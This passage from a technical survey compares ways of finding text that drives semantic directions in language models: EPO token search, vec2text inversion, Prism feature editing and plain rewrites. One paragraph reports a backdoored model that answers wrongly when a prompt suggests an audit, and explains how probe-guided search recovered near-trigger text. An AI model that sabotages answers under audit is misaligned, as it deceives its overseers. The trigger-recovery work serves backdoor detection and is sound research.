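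GPT-4o did best on the stories, where fluency matters more. It had the advantage of being given the target word, which GPT-4o inside EPO-Assist was not. Some of EPO's solutions scored well without changing the story in the intended way. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, EPO had to make "rash" the likely verdict. It inserted a string of words about shingles, fever and headache, so the model predicted "rash" in the sense of the skin condition.

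Multi-token triggers were the hardest to find. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never found a two- or three-token password. Changing one token at a time gives no sign of progress if the effect appears only when the whole phrase is present. The same kind of interaction between tokens makes summing separate token edits fail.

The most relevant result for semantic directions comes from a model that gives wrong answers when the prompt suggests an audit. Searching for text that made wrong answers likely never recovered this trigger. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe to detect it and used EPO to maximise the activation along the probe's direction. The resulting texts were much closer to the trigger and produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. A direction inside a model can therefore guide a search for words that produce its effect, at least when there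 are examples from which to find the direction.

Maximising a feature gives the most extreme text the search can find, but a user editing a prompt may want the same request made only slightly more formal. Editing would require a target value for the feature instead of a maximum, and a penalty for changing the meaning.

### Decoding a whole passage

Token searches have trouble producing fluent text because they mostly change words one by one. An alternative is to encode the whole passage as a single vector, edit that vector and have a trained decoder write a new passage from it. The decoder can change many words together. The vectors come from text embedding models, which place passages with similar meanings close together. A passage whose vector is only close to the edited one is therefore more likely to be good enough than a token that is only close.

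*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced vec2text, a decoder for such vectors. As *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) describes it, one network turns the vector into 16 made-up tokens and writes a first guess from them. A second network receives the target vector e, the vector ê of the current guess, the difference e − ê and the guess itself, and writes a better guess. This second step repeats until the cosine similarity between e and ê stops improving. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) avoids training a decoder for each embedding model by having a language model propose text and keeping the text whose embedding is closest to the target.

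Vec2text reproduced none of the 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly after one correction step and 40.2% after 20. The BLEU score, which measures phrase overlap from 0 to 100, rose from 50.7 to 83.9. Longer passages are harder to reconstruct. With a different embedding model, the BLEU score after one step was 44.1 for passages of about 32 tokens and 29.9 for passages of about 81.

After one step, the average cosine similarity was already 0.96, although no passage was exactly right. Much of the wording therefore depends on very small differences between vectors, so an edit of similar size could be lost among the decoder's errors. An edited vector also doesn't correspond to any real passage. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) describes adding noise to vectors to protect texts from this kind of decoding, and an edit that moves a vector too far from those of real passages might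 make it hard to decode in the same way.

### Prism and the evidence for composed edits

Prism, a research tool that Linus Lee built in 2024, edits sentence vectors and decodes them into text. Lee trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors of about 31 million sentences and had GPT-4 label the resulting features. To edit a sentence, he added features to its vector, then turned the result back into text with a decoder he had trained earlier.

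He claims that several edits combine naturally. In his main example, he starts from a statement about research on software for thinking and adds three features, for historical analysis, baking and the sea. The output clearly reflects all three, with shipwrecks, cake decorations and sailing, but it is no longer about software. The edit therefore has its intended effects but fails to preserve the rest of the statement.

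Lee also tried to make edits more precise. Plain addition often activates related features as well, so he adjusts the edited vector e by gradient descent to minimise

‖S(e) − s*‖²

where S(e) is the list of feature values that the autoencoder finds in e, and s* is the list one wants. With the sea feature, this kept more of the original wording than addition did, although it still turned "dreamers" into "swimmers". In Lee's experience, addition suits broad changes of topic or style, and the adjusted version suits specific ones.

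All of this evidence consists of examples that Lee selected. Prism's numerical score measures how well GPT-4's labels fit the features, not how well the edits work. Lee considers the method a proof of concept that can't yet compete with prompting a larger model to edit the text.

*iBERT* (2025) measures edits to text vectors. It removes the component most closely tied to a style, then checks how far the vector moves towards texts without that style and how far it moves with respect to other styles. This is a useful test of side effects, but it stays within the vector space, so it can't show whether decoding the edited vector would produce a sentence with the intended style and the same content.

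A convincing test would apply the four-run comparison to decoded passages and have judges score both attributes and how well the meaning is preserved. The run with neither edit is essential because the decoder changes the text even when the vector is unedited.

### Compared with asking for a rewrite

For most purposes, it is easier to ask a language model to make the prompt friendlier and more formal than to edit a vector and turn it back into text. The result is readable, the model can change many words together, and a single request can name both edits. This approach also works without access to the model's vectors. The gradient searches need that access and many steps for each prompt, while Prism needs its own encoder, decoder and dictionary of features.

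The direct comparisons mostly support this. GPT-4o did best on the ContextBench stories, and language models wrote the prompts that outscored most steering methods in AxBench. Wen and colleagues compared PEZ's prompts for describing pictures with those from a tool that combines a captioning model with a large bank of keywords. On one set of pictures, the tool's prompts of up to 77 tokens scored 0.707 for similarity to the original, and PEZ's eight-token prompts scored 0.697. When the tool was also limited to eight tokens, it scored 0.539. Search can therefore find unusually short prompts, though they contain some gibberish.

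Gradient search has a clear advantage over asking a model for a rewrite when words don't describe the target well, because the request relies on that description. One ContextBench feature had a misleading label and mostly responded to the digit "1". GPT-4o followed the label and failed, while EPO found text that activated the feature strongly.

A rewrite also gives less control over strength, since words like "slightly" are imprecise. One could recover some of that control by using the semantic direction to choose between rewrites rather than to create them. For example, a language model could write 20 versions of the prompt, and one could measure how far each moves the activations along the friendly direction. If the target is a shift of 0.3 and three of the versions score 0.1, 0.35 and 0.9, the version that scores 0.35 is the best of the three. With two directions, one would choose the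 version closest to both targets.

Every candidate would be readable, so nobody would need to decode a vector. The measurement could still be wrong, as it was for "rash", but choosing among 20 sensible rewrites gives far fewer opportunities to exploit such errors than a free search over tokens. The chosen prompt would also need testing on the model's output.
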